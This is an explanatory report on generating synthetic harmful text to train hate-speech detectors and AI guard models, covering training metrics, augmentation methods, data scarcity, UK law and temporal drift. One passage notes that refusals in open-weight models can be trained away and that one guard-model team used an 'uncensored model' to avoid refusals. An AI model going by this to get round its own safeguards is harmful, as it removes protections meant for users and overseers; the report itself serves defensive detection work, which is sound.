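# Synthetic harmful data for training detectors, and why language models are poor at writing it on request

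## How detectors learn from examples, and where synthetic data comes in

Synthetic harmful data is hateful, abusive or dangerous text that a language model writes or alters so that developers can train and test software to recognise such text. A detector here means any trained model that decides whether a text is harmful. Social media companies run detectors on what their users post, and AI companies run them on what people ask a chatbot and on what it answers. Every detector needs examples of the text it has to detect, and real examples are hard to obtain. A language model could supply the missing examples quickly, since it can write thousands of sentences in an hour, but the companies with the best language models train them to decline this kind of request.

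### Training a detector

Detection is a form of text classification, which *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines as assigning predefined labels to a text. Suppose a gardening forum bans sales posts and wants software to find them. Its moderators label a few thousand old posts 1 (an offer to sell) or 0 (anything else). "Six tomato seedlings, two pounds each, collect today" gets a 1, and "My tomato seedlings have gone yellow, any ideas?" gets a 0. The developers then take a small language model that already encodes much about English (BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a common choice in this literature) and add a final layer that estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, the probability that a post is an offer to sell. The first estimates are little better than guesses. After each batch of posts, an algorithm compares the estimates with the labels and shifts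 the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have brought the estimates closer to the labels.

"Better" here means a lower penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the estimate for the seedling sale is 0.3, the penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20; if the estimate is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. In *ToxiCraft*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) write the general case as a dataset D of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training consists of making the average penalty over D as small as possible. They are concerned about the harmful texts, which are usually a tiny part of D. Once training ends, the developers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the detector flags every text that scores above it.

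The model picks up whatever separates the 1s from the 0s in the examples, because the procedure doesn't define selling. If every sale in the training set involves tomatoes, a detector can do well on that set by reacting to the word "tomato". It will then flag the text about yellow tomato seedlings and miss an offer of a second-hand spade.

Real detectors fail in this way. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier dataset in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a detector trained on it can score well by labelling every such mention toxic. The remedy is a training set that includes many kinds of harmful text as well as harmless look-alikes, which are acceptable texts that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones, like the post about yellow seedlings.

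### Posts, requests and answers

The older use of detectors is to enforce platforms' rules about what people may post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cold start" problem, in which no system can detect a kind of abuse before it has labelled examples of it, and human moderators cannot label fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech. Running a large language model over every post is often too slow and too expensive, so platforms tend to keep the large models for doubtful cases and check most posts with small, fast detectors, which need training data in bulk.

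In the newer setting, the detector checks the requests going into an AI system or the answers coming out, and people in the field call it a guard model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes one that reads each request before the chatbot does and helps the application decide whether to allow it, block it, log it or pass it to a human. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes guard models that check both requests and answers. The request check comes first, and the answer check is a backstop for problems that enter by another route, such as a document the AI system retrieves. The fast version of these models takes about 50 milliseconds per check.

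A dangerous request can be polite, so vocabulary is an even poorer guide to harm here than on a forum. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a would-be arsonist and a fire investigator, who both write about accelerants and ignition points.

### Measuring a detector

Developers test a detector on labelled texts that they kept out of training. Take 100 such texts, 10 of them harmful, and a detector that gives these results:

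| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 73% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, which gives full recall but low precision, or by flagging only the text it scores as most likely to be harmful, which gives low recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

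Accuracy is a poor measure for this task. The detector above classifies 94 of 100 texts correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would classify 90 correctly. Some papers report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for the harmful label and the F1 for the harmless one. In the example, the harmless F1 is 97%, which brings macro-F1 to 85%. A reader who mistakes that for the F1 on harmful texts will considerably overestimate the detector.

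Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Good training data is one of the few things that can reduce both missed harm and false alarms at once. The smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models averages an F1 of 90.9% over seven public tests, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and misses 9.5% of the harmful requests.

### Asking a model for examples

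Developers can instruct the generator, the model that writes the synthetic data, in two basic ways. In generation from scratch, they give it only a description ("posts that offer plants for sale") and ask for examples. In generation from a seed, they also give it a real example to imitate, vary or rewrite.

*SingGuard-NSFA* shows both at a large scale. Its developers wrote descriptions of 160 kinds of risky request and gave each to 74 generators, which makes up to 11,840 prompts without examples. For each description, the generators returned pairs of texts, one risky and one a harmless look-alike. In the second stage, the developers picked at most one risky text per generator and description and gave it back to the generators as an example for further pairs. Because these "seeds" were also machine-written, this stage added variety but did not draw on real requests. The paper uses "seed" more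 loosely than this report, where a seed is always a real text.

How readily a generator writes harmful examples depends on its training. An aligned model has been trained, after pretraining on large amounts of text, to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Public chatbots are aligned models. A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones, and laboratories normally keep such models internal. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it and retrain it. Many open-weight models are aligned when they are released, but their developers can't stop others from training the refusals away. *UniGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, reports using an "uncensored model" to write part of the training data to avoid refusals.

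### From word swapping to ToxiGen

Researchers were making synthetic training examples before language models could write convincing text. The simplest methods edit a real post and keep its label. In *Augment to Prevent*, Rizos, Hemker and Schuller (2019) swapped words for similar ones. Their program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. It accepts a replacement if the similarity passes a threshold and the part of speech matches. For example, "Let us take a break" becomes "let them take a break". They reasoned that a hateful sentence stays hateful whichever group it names, and that training on several versions makes a detector rely on the rest of the sentence rather than the group's name. They also tried shifting words around and generating sentences with a small neural network. On their largest dataset, where under 6% of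 the tweets were hate speech, their augmentation framework raised recall on hate speech by 30 percentage points and macro-F1 by 5.7.

Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by machine-translating it into another language and then back again. The two translations introduce small distortions, which produce a new sentence with roughly the same meaning. *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020) describes a version for toxic comments that uses Spanish, French, Hindi and German as intermediate languages.

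Any such edit can make the label wrong. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues, 2024) found that back-translation changed the true label in 0.3 to 1.5% of cases, and that letting BERT fill in replacement words changed it in more than 6%. Only two of the study's five datasets concern abuse, so these figures are not specific to hate speech. A more basic limit is that editing a post does not produce a new one, so a thousand paraphrases of the tomato sale would still not mention spades.

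Researchers tried to produce new sentences with adversarial networks, in which a generator writes texts, a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. In *HateGAN*, Cao and Lee (2020) added a toxicity scorer, so that the generator was rewarded for tweets that were both realistic and hateful. They report an average gain of 5% in F1 on the hate class, but their results also show that rebalancing the training data can do better. For one classifier, adding generated tweets raised F1 on hate speech from 48.2 to 51.4, while showing the existing hateful tweets more often raised it to 56.2. The generated tweets gave better precision, 68.0 against 58.2.

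Pretrained language models let researchers generate much more synthetic text. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) used OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. For each of five datasets, they trained one copy further on the real hate speech and another on the harmless posts. They let each copy generate text freely, then used a BERT detector to filter the supposedly hateful output, discarding about two thirds of it. Adding 240,000 synthetic texts to datasets of 6,000 to 53,000 real ones raised average F1 by 3% to 13% in relative terms, depending on the detector. Nearly all of the gain came from higher recall. The synthetic texts added hateful words that the original data lacked, which Wullach and colleagues thought was the main benefit. They did not expect the wider vocabulary to help much with sarcasm or veiled hostility.

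ToxiGen focused on veiled hostility. Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted toxic statements without slurs or swearwords, and an equal number of harmless statements about the same people. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, without retraining it. They collected example sentences about each of 13 minority groups, taking toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit and harmless ones from blogs and news articles, and showed GPT-3 a handful at a time. GPT-3 tended to continue with another sentence of the same kind. The researchers read the output, added the best sentences to their examples and repeated the process. The result was 274,186 statements, half of them meant to be toxic and 98% free of explicit language. For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used an existing detector to steer GPT-3's choice of words towards toxic statements that the detector would miss and harmless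 ones that it would flag.

People who read a sample of 792 machine-written statements took about 90% of them for human writing. The labels were less reliable. A statement was labeled toxic in the training data if the examples that prompted it were toxic, but in a check on 62 toxic prompts, human readers agreed with that label for only 68% of the statements GPT-3 wrote without steering. Training on the data still improved two detectors, which were scored on the chance that they rate a random toxic text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On three collections of human-written text, HateBERT's scores rose from a range of 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. The second detector gained less, between 0.05 and 0.09.

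That work only required GPT-3 to continue the text it was given, not to comply with a request. Later models follow instructions, which should have made the job much easier, since a developer can now describe the wanted text in a sentence instead of searching for examples. But their makers also trained them to decline harmful requests, and Kath and colleagues cite a comparison of leading chatbots in which some would not write abusive text at all.

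*HaloGuard 1.0* sorts recent guard models by where their training data comes from. Some, such as Llama Guard (2023), are trained on collected and annotated texts. Others use a mixture of real and synthetic data. A third group, which includes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and HaloGuard itself, uses training data that a model generates from a written policy. HaloGuard's corpus has 1.26 million texts, about 440,000 of them harmful.

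### The argument for synthetic harmful data

Put as premises, the case runs like this:

1. A detector needs many varied examples of the harm it has to catch.
2. Collected data does not supply them, because it is too scarce, too old and too unbalanced.
3. Language models can write the examples that are missing.
4. Detectors trained on such text work on real text.

If all four premises hold, developers have good reason to train detectors on synthetic harmful data. But one can fail while the others hold. A shortage of real examples doesn't mean a model will write usable ones, and a model may write fluent, plausible abuse that teaches a detector nothing about what people actually post. The following sections test each premise, starting with the claim that real examples are scarce.

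## Scarcity: why real harmful examples are hard to collect and keep

Harmful text is plentiful online. Twitter users posted about 375 million tweets on 21 September 2022, and researchers later found that an average of 0.7% of tweets in samples from that day were hateful. At that rate, users posted about 2.6 million hateful tweets in 24 hours. But developers lack harmful text that they can find among everything else, pay people to label, and lawfully keep and share. Each of these conditions reduces the supply, and synthetic data makes up for some of the losses better than others.

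### How rare harmful text is

Most hate speech datasets can't show how common hate speech is, because their makers chose posts that were likely to contain it. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead used random samples of 20,000 original tweets from one September day for each of eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. Across the twelve samples, the share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets labelled offensive, such as ordinary insults and swearing, were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones.

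Some kinds of harm are much rarer in requests to AI systems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation system in the GPT-3 period. In the paper's sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

The number of random texts that people must label is the number of harmful examples wanted divided by the prevalence of harmful text. For 5,000 examples at a prevalence of 0.5%, that is 5,000 / 0.005, or 1,000,000 texts.

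| Kind of text | Prevalence | Random texts to label for 5,000 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets from India | 1.7% | 294,000 |
| Hate speech, average of the twelve samples | 0.7% | 714,000 |
| Worked example | 0.5% | 1,000,000 |
| Hate speech, tweets from Kenya | 0.2% | 2,500,000 |
| Self-harm, prompts to OpenAI's models | 0.04% | 12,500,000 |
| Hateful threats, prompts to OpenAI's models | 0.017% | 29,400,000 |

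If one judgement takes ten seconds and three people judge each text, labelling a million texts takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. At a prevalence of 0.5%, those texts would include about 5,000 harmful ones, far fewer than the roughly 440,000 in HaloGuard's corpus. Collecting that many at the same prevalence would mean reading about 88 million texts.

### Searching instead of sampling

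Developers therefore tend to search for words common in hateful posts and label only the results. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024) note in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* that most work on hate speech detection uses Twitter and keywords of this kind. Waseem and Hovy built one widely used dataset, published in 2016, by manually searching for common terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, according to *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023).

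Filtering tweets before labeling them can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Hate Lingo* (2018) kept only tweets that used an expression from Hatebase, a public list of hate terms, and that also mentioned another account and addressed someone as "you". This left 28,318 tweets, and annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of them to be hate speech. At that rate, collecting 5,000 hateful examples requires about 5,100 labels instead of a million.

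But the collection then contains only posts that use expressions on the list, so a detector trained on it can miss hate in other words. The list also determines which targets of hate appear in the collection. Tonneau and colleagues found that political groups were the target of up to 66% of hate in their German sample, and that the groups academic datasets emphasise are often not the ones people attack most on the platform.

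Existing hate speech detectors had a mean average precision of 87.2% on a suite of hand-built test cases and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on random samples of tweets. Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Part of the drop comes from the rarity of hateful tweets, since harmless posts produce more false alarms when there are more of them. A detector that scored the random tweets at random would get less than 1%. The detectors also mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Tweets that were merely offensive made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best detectors rated most hateful in each sample. No detector reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time in any sample.

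A more careful way to search is active learning, which uses an early version of the detector to select the texts that people label next. Markov and colleagues took some texts from OpenAI's traffic at random, some because the current detector scored them as likely to be harmful, and some because it scored them near 0.5, where it was least certain. For rare kinds of harm, this found up to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling. It still favours the kinds of text the detector can already partly recognise, although the random share limits this bias.

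Active learning also needs a detector to start from. Markov and colleagues could find hardly any public data on self-harm and very graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples. They used templates with randomly chosen details, such as the narrator and the type of text, and people labelled the output. The team used the generated texts to train both the first detector and the annotators. Where a category still had very few real examples after several rounds, they showed GPT-3 those examples and asked for more. The new examples noticeably improved the detector.

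They also tried adding twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled ones, taking each label from the prompt without checking it. This made the detector worse. They suspected that unchecked synthetic text helps only when a developer has almost no other data.

### The people who label

Rare harm is expensive to label even when the annotators are good. HateDay's 36 annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement passed a set level, and then made 720,000 judgements. At the average prevalence, this yielded about 1,700 hateful tweets, or one for every 430 judgements. It is also hard to check annotators by how often they agree with an auditor. When harm is rare, they can agree on most texts and still miss the harmful ones, just as a detector can be accurate overall and miss them. OpenAI's auditors instead checked ten texts per category that annotators had marked harmful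 and ten to which the detector gave a high probability of harm.

Labelling harmful text can also hurt the people who do it. Evans and colleagues cite press reports that people who did this work for ChatGPT's developer suffered psychological harm, and note that content moderators have described post-traumatic stress from the material they reviewed. These accounts don't establish how common such harm is or how much reading causes it. Efficient searching probably increases annotators' exposure. About one in 140 random tweets is hateful, while a keyword collection like that of *Hate Lingo* contains almost nothing else.

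Synthetic data only partly relieves this. Someone still has to check whether the generated text is labeled correctly, and a convincing threat is unpleasant to read even when a model wrote it. However, a developer can ask people to check only a sample, and the text contains no real victims.

### Datasets that shrink

Many hate speech datasets contain only ID numbers and labels, not the text of the posts. Researchers leave the text out because social media platforms often forbid them to republish it and because they worry about users' privacy. Users of the dataset must download the posts from the platform again. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, lists eight that work this way. Later users lose an example whenever its author deletes the post or the platform suspends the account, and moderators are trying to remove the same hateful posts that these datasets collect.

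Evans and colleagues measured the loss when they tried to combine existing datasets. Of 127,491 tweets in three collections, 45.6% were no longer available. Deleted tweets and accounts caused 47% of the losses, and suspensions 43%. Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the worst affected. Only 12 of its 1,970 tweets labelled racist were left, and suspended accounts had posted 1,920 of the missing ones. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) describes an earlier download of the same dataset that was missing no more than about 5% of the racist and sexist tweets. In another collection, of condescendingly sexist tweets, Evans and colleagues could still retrieve 2,411 of 7,210, but only 631 remained after they removed retweets of the same text.

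Ordinary tweets disappear as well, though less completely. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that losses are fast in the first days and then settle at about 0.6% a month, which would remove about 7% of the remaining tweets in a year. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, used an archive that had saved tweets as people posted them. In October 2021, he could still download 61% of a random sample from 2020, but only 15% of tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had suspended in large numbers. The surviving tweets are therefore a skewed sample, and a detector trained on them learns mainly from abuse that moderators tolerated or missed.

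Datasets can avoid this decay by including the text of the tweets. One of the three collections that Evans and colleagues checked did so, storing the text apart from the ID numbers to protect the people who wrote it. When they checked, 46% of its tweets had vanished from Twitter, but the dataset was intact. Where a platform's terms forbid sharing text, the alternative is to share IDs and have researchers download the tweets again. *Toxic Bias* (2023) notes that this has become harder.

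Requests to chatbots are even more private. OpenAI could train on its own traffic after masking personal details, but outside developers don't have that traffic, and public datasets are a poor substitute. Markov and colleagues found that detectors trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's prompts, which were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in those datasets.

### Material that is illegal to hold

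Criminal law is the obstacle to collecting child sexual abuse material. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that making, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK, including AI-generated images. Developers there therefore cannot lawfully synthesise examples as a substitute for collecting them. Possessing written advice on how to abuse children sexually is also an offence.

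Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may provide an exception. Since 29 June 2026, it has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against a list of offences. The government first planned this for tools that generate abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extends the plan to extreme pornography and to intimate images made or shared without consent.

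The section does not by itself give anyone a defence. Ministers must first make regulations, which they do not appear to have made by early December 2026, and then authorise particular testers. They can impose conditions on testers and charge them fees. Testers may investigate only whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or could be used to produce it. An AI company could therefore find out whether its image model will generate abuse imagery. The section does not mention collecting or generating such imagery to train a detector, which is a different activity.

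Even so, demand for these detectors is growing. Software can recognise an abuse image that the police already know by comparing it with a database, and the Home Office's database has millions of files. A new image has no match, so software normally needs a trained detector to recognise what it shows. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that from February 2027, if Parliament approves, the regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse material in public posts. Unless the law changes, only bodies with special permission can supply training examples in the UK, even if language or image models can produce them.

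### Languages, groups and rules without examples

Sometimes nobody has collected any examples. Tonneau and colleagues found no openly available hate speech detector built for Kenya. On random tweets, the best detectors reached an average precision of 23.1% across the study's five European languages, compared with 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Caste-based hate appeared only in the Indian sample, so data collected elsewhere would probably contain none.

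Pooling datasets helps less than the size of the pool suggests. The largest pool that Evans and colleagues assembled had 202,140 entries, 81,289 of them biased or hateful. Just 23 concerned age, and detectors trained on the pool scored an F1 of zero for that group. The team also had to reconcile datasets that defined hate, abuse and offence differently. Existing labels are even less useful to a company that writes a new rule, because none of them records whether a text breaks it.

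Some harm is also too subtle to find in large quantities. For *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted posts in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption become hateful when combined. An existing collection of nearly 150,000 posts contained mostly simpler cases, so they had models write captions for 7,506 candidates, which people then reviewed.

### Detectors that read a policy

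The scarcity of real examples matters less if a detector needs no training examples. A large language model can read a policy and a post and decide whether the post breaks the rules. When the rules change, the developer edits the policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which return a verdict along with their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them particularly for new or changing harms and for developers with too few samples to train a good detector. Synthetic data is meant to help in the same situations.

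It is unclear how accurate such models are. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that detectors trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. When the models had to apply several policies at once, the larger one got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, then a leading general model. This measure is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get every label right for only 47% of texts. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, trained detectors also beat two language models that worked from a prompt alone, but the language models were small ones from 2024. General models have improved a lot since these comparisons, so the gap may have closed.

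Cost and delay are a stronger reply, and they already lead platforms to keep large models for doubtful cases. Twitter's 375 million tweets in a day come to more than 4,300 a second, and OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is hard to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI uses smaller, faster detectors to choose which texts its own internal policy-reading model checks, and sometimes lets that model finish checking a text after the user already has the answer. The small detectors still have to learn from examples, and any harmful text they miss never reaches the large model.

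However, the large model could supply those examples by labelling a million real posts once, and the small detector could then do the daily work. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment on media bias in which three language models labelled 48,330 sentences by majority vote. Detectors trained on those labels came close to or beat detectors trained on experts' labels, and they outperformed the language models that produced the labels. If this carries over to abuse, it removes much of the labelling cost, and with it one of the better arguments for synthetic data. But this approach needs a million real posts, which a large platform has and the developer of a new guard model may not. Nobody has a backlog of posts about a kind of abuse that began last week.

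Errors are also harder to control. Kath and colleagues cite a comparison in which some instruction-following models consistently labelled too little text as abusive, while models trained more heavily on human preferences, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. Each group erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so rewording the instructions did not fix the problem. Those models are old, and newer ones may be less biased. But a developer who finds that a trained detector flags the word "tomato" can add harmless tomato posts and retrain it, whereas changing a written policy to fix one error can also change how unrelated texts are classified. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard gives only partly helps to explain such errors, since OpenAI warns that it can misstate the policy.

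Researchers who rely on someone else's detector also risk losing access to it. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, outperformed the openly available hate speech detectors in seven of the eight languages Tonneau and colleagues studied. Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) argues that researchers should build and govern such tools themselves.

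Testing any detector requires labelled harmful text. Suppose a detector catches about 80% of hateful posts, and its developer wants to measure that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula, 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², gives about 246 hateful posts. If 0.5% of posts are hateful, finding that many means labelling about 49,000 random posts. HateDay's Kenyan sample, with about 40 hateful tweets among 20,000, would give a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The policy-reading model cannot label its own test data, because every mistake it made would count as a correct answer.

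## Temporal lag: harmful language changes faster than datasets

A dataset can go out of date even if it loses none of its posts, because people coin new insults and attack new groups. The temporal lag is the time between when an expression or target first appears and when a detector trained on it is released. A generator might shorten this lag by supplying examples before enough real ones exist.

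### From a new phrase to a new detector

Suppose the gardening forum's detector catches most sales posts, and sellers start to write that their seedlings are "looking for a new home". The lag begins with the first such post. The moderators may take weeks to notice, because they have to rely on complaints to find posts the detector misses. They then collect and label examples, along with harmless posts that use the same phrase, such as a question about where to move a rose bush. By the time the developers have retrained the detector, checked that it still handles older posts, and released it, the sellers may be using another phrase.

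More money speeds up most of these stages, but not always collection. If a platform receives 100,000 posts a day and one in 20,000 uses the new expression, about five appear each day. Even if moderators found every one, they would need 100 days to collect 500, because most of the posts haven't been written yet, whereas a generator could write 500 in minutes.

### What changes

People coin words, such as "doomscrolling", and give old words new meanings. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) mentions "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that became a political insult. New targets appear when events give people someone to blame, as the Covid-19 pandemic did. Views of what is offensive also change, so moderators ban language they used to allow, or members of a group reclaim a slur and use it among themselves.

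*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) divides such changes into two types. Virtual drift is a change in the mix of incoming texts, p(X), and real drift is a change in the probability that a given text counts as abusive, p(y|X). New words and targets mainly cause virtual drift, and a developer can respond by adding examples. A new rule causes real drift and makes some old labels wrong. Adding synthetic text doesn't correct those labels, so someone has to find the affected examples and relabel or remove them.

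Reclaimed slurs are even harder, because the same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on who writes it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate such words, points out that the text often contains no information about the speaker. Adding more text-only examples would not supply that information.

### Hatevolution and the share of hateful comments

In their first experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues had 20 models label about 3,000 Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022, and calculated F1 for each year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best overall, but its F1 on hateful comments fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful comments and better on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older associations, such as gammon with ham, and so miss newer ones.

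A lag in training data cannot explain GPT-4o's result, because its data runs to October 2023, after the last comment was posted. A simpler cause is that hateful comments make up a smaller share of the sample in later years. If a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share π of the texts is hateful, then

F1 = 2rπ / (π + rπ + f(1 − π)).

A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.8 / 1.05, or 0.76, if half the comments are hateful. If 30% are hateful, the same detector has an F1 of 0.48 / 0.75, or 0.64.

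*Hatevolution* does not list the share of hateful comments in each year, but it can be estimated from the scores of one weak model, FLAN-T5-small. That model scored zero on hateful comments in every year, evidently because it labeled every comment respectful. Its F1 on the harmless label is therefore 2s / (1 + s), where s is the share of harmless comments. Its scores of 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022 imply that about 50% of the comments were hateful in 2017 and about 29% in 2022. Combined with GPT-4o's F1 on each label, these shares imply that GPT-4o found about 81% of the hateful comments in both years, whereas its recall should have dropped if it had failed to recognize new forms of hate. Its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The smaller share of hateful comments accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall in GPT-4o's F1 on hateful comments, and the higher false-positive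 rate accounts for the rest.

The comments are also a poor sample of changing English. They come from a collection centred on Singapore and described in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023). Of its 3,000 test comments, 2,476 are in Indonesian and only 37 are in English. The English version that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used is apparently a Google translation, which probably lost much of the slang. Most of the "hateful" class is also not hate speech in the usual sense, because the label covers any attack on an identifiable target. Of the 945 attacks, 679 target individuals and 81 target social groups.

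The second experiment in *Hatevolution* tests new words more directly. It uses 341 pairs of sentences that differ in one expression. One sentence has a familiar expression, and the other has a word, phrase or meaning that emerged between 2020 and 2023. Both sentences mean the same thing, so a model should label them alike. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs, with a maximum of 16%. GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. Perspective API changed its label on only 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1, 0.71.

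These results are also hard to attribute to lag. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ends in September 2021, yet it changed its label on the same share of pairs, 12.4%, for expressions from 2020 and from 2022. The share for 2021 was 21.8%. The experiment also doesn't include pairs in which an ordinary synonym replaces the familiar word, so it is unclear how many labels would change after any rewording. The researchers' examples, such as "long covid", are not insults. The experiment shows that unfamiliar vocabulary can change a detector's label, but it provides little evidence about whether the detector would recognise a new slur.

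Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in these experiments with their rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and all the 90% confidence intervals included zero. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on other text, but the translation or the labels could explain the difference in rankings as easily as the passage of time could.

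### Older and fresher training data

Several later papers, including *Hatevolution*, cite *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that detectors decay. The study trained AlBERTo, a version of BERT for Italian tweets, on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017, most of them about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and tested it on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those months, F1 on hate speech fell from 0.56 to 0.33, although recall rose from 0.54 to 0.71. The hateful share of the test tweets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. A detector with September's recall and false-positive rate would score an F1 of 0.32 at February's share, so the changed mix is enough to explain the whole decline.

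Keeping the test posts the same and varying the age of the training data avoids this problem. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) argues that a test on a single period can show only whether newer training data helps, not whether a model deteriorates. But a developer needs to know whether newer data helps before paying for an update.

Florio and colleagues also found that AlBERTo did as well on October's tweets when trained only on September's 1,991 tweets as when trained on the 11,009 older ones. By February, with five months of fresh tweets to train on, it did much better than the version trained on the older tweets. Some of that advantage may not come from freshness. The fresh training tweets belong to the same collection as the test tweets, and the researchers' download method cut the older ones off at 140 characters, while the test tweets are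 complete.

Justen and colleagues had cleaner data, consisting of 256,173 reader comments from one German newspaper, whose moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. They trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to the start of November 2019 and another on an equal number from the whole period up to June 2020. They then tested both classifiers on the same later comments, which neither had seen in training. The table gives macro-F1 for both studies.

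| Test texts | Older training data | Fresher training data |
|---|---|---|
| Italian tweets, October 2018 | 0.674 | 0.679 |
| Italian tweets, February 2019 | 0.587 | 0.679 |
| German comments, November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| German comments, June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The German gap grew from about 4 points to 10 in seven months, even though only a third of the fresher training data came from the test period. The share of abusive comments cannot explain this, because both classifiers were tested on the same comments. The pandemic probably explains much of it. The word "corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the comments of March and April 2020 but never in the older training data. These classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs in their data, so a modern language model, trained on far more text, would probably lose less performance.

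Detectors perform much worse on newer text in some datasets but hardly worse in others. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* trained detectors on the oldest 70% of each of five datasets and tested them on the newest 15%, keeping the proportion of abusive text constant. Compared with random splits, macro-F1 was 16.9 points lower on Waseem and Hovy's English tweets, which span 33 months, and 9.7 points lower on an Italian dataset that spans 26. The loss was under one point on the other three datasets. Two of those cover ten months or less, but the third contains Chinese comments about gender spanning eight years.

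How the data was collected may explain the difference. The Chinese dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", while Waseem and Hovy's search terms included an Australian cooking show, and abuse of its contestants dominates the newest tweets in their dataset. A detector that had never seen the contestants' names tended to miss this abuse. Even a model previously trained on hate speech found only 40% of the abusive tweets in the newest part, compared with 84% in a random sample. Removing words tied to particular topics reduced that model's loss in macro-F1 from 12.9 points to 9.7. The newest tweets were not inherently harder, since a general language model with no training on the dataset did 7.2 points better on them than on the random sample.

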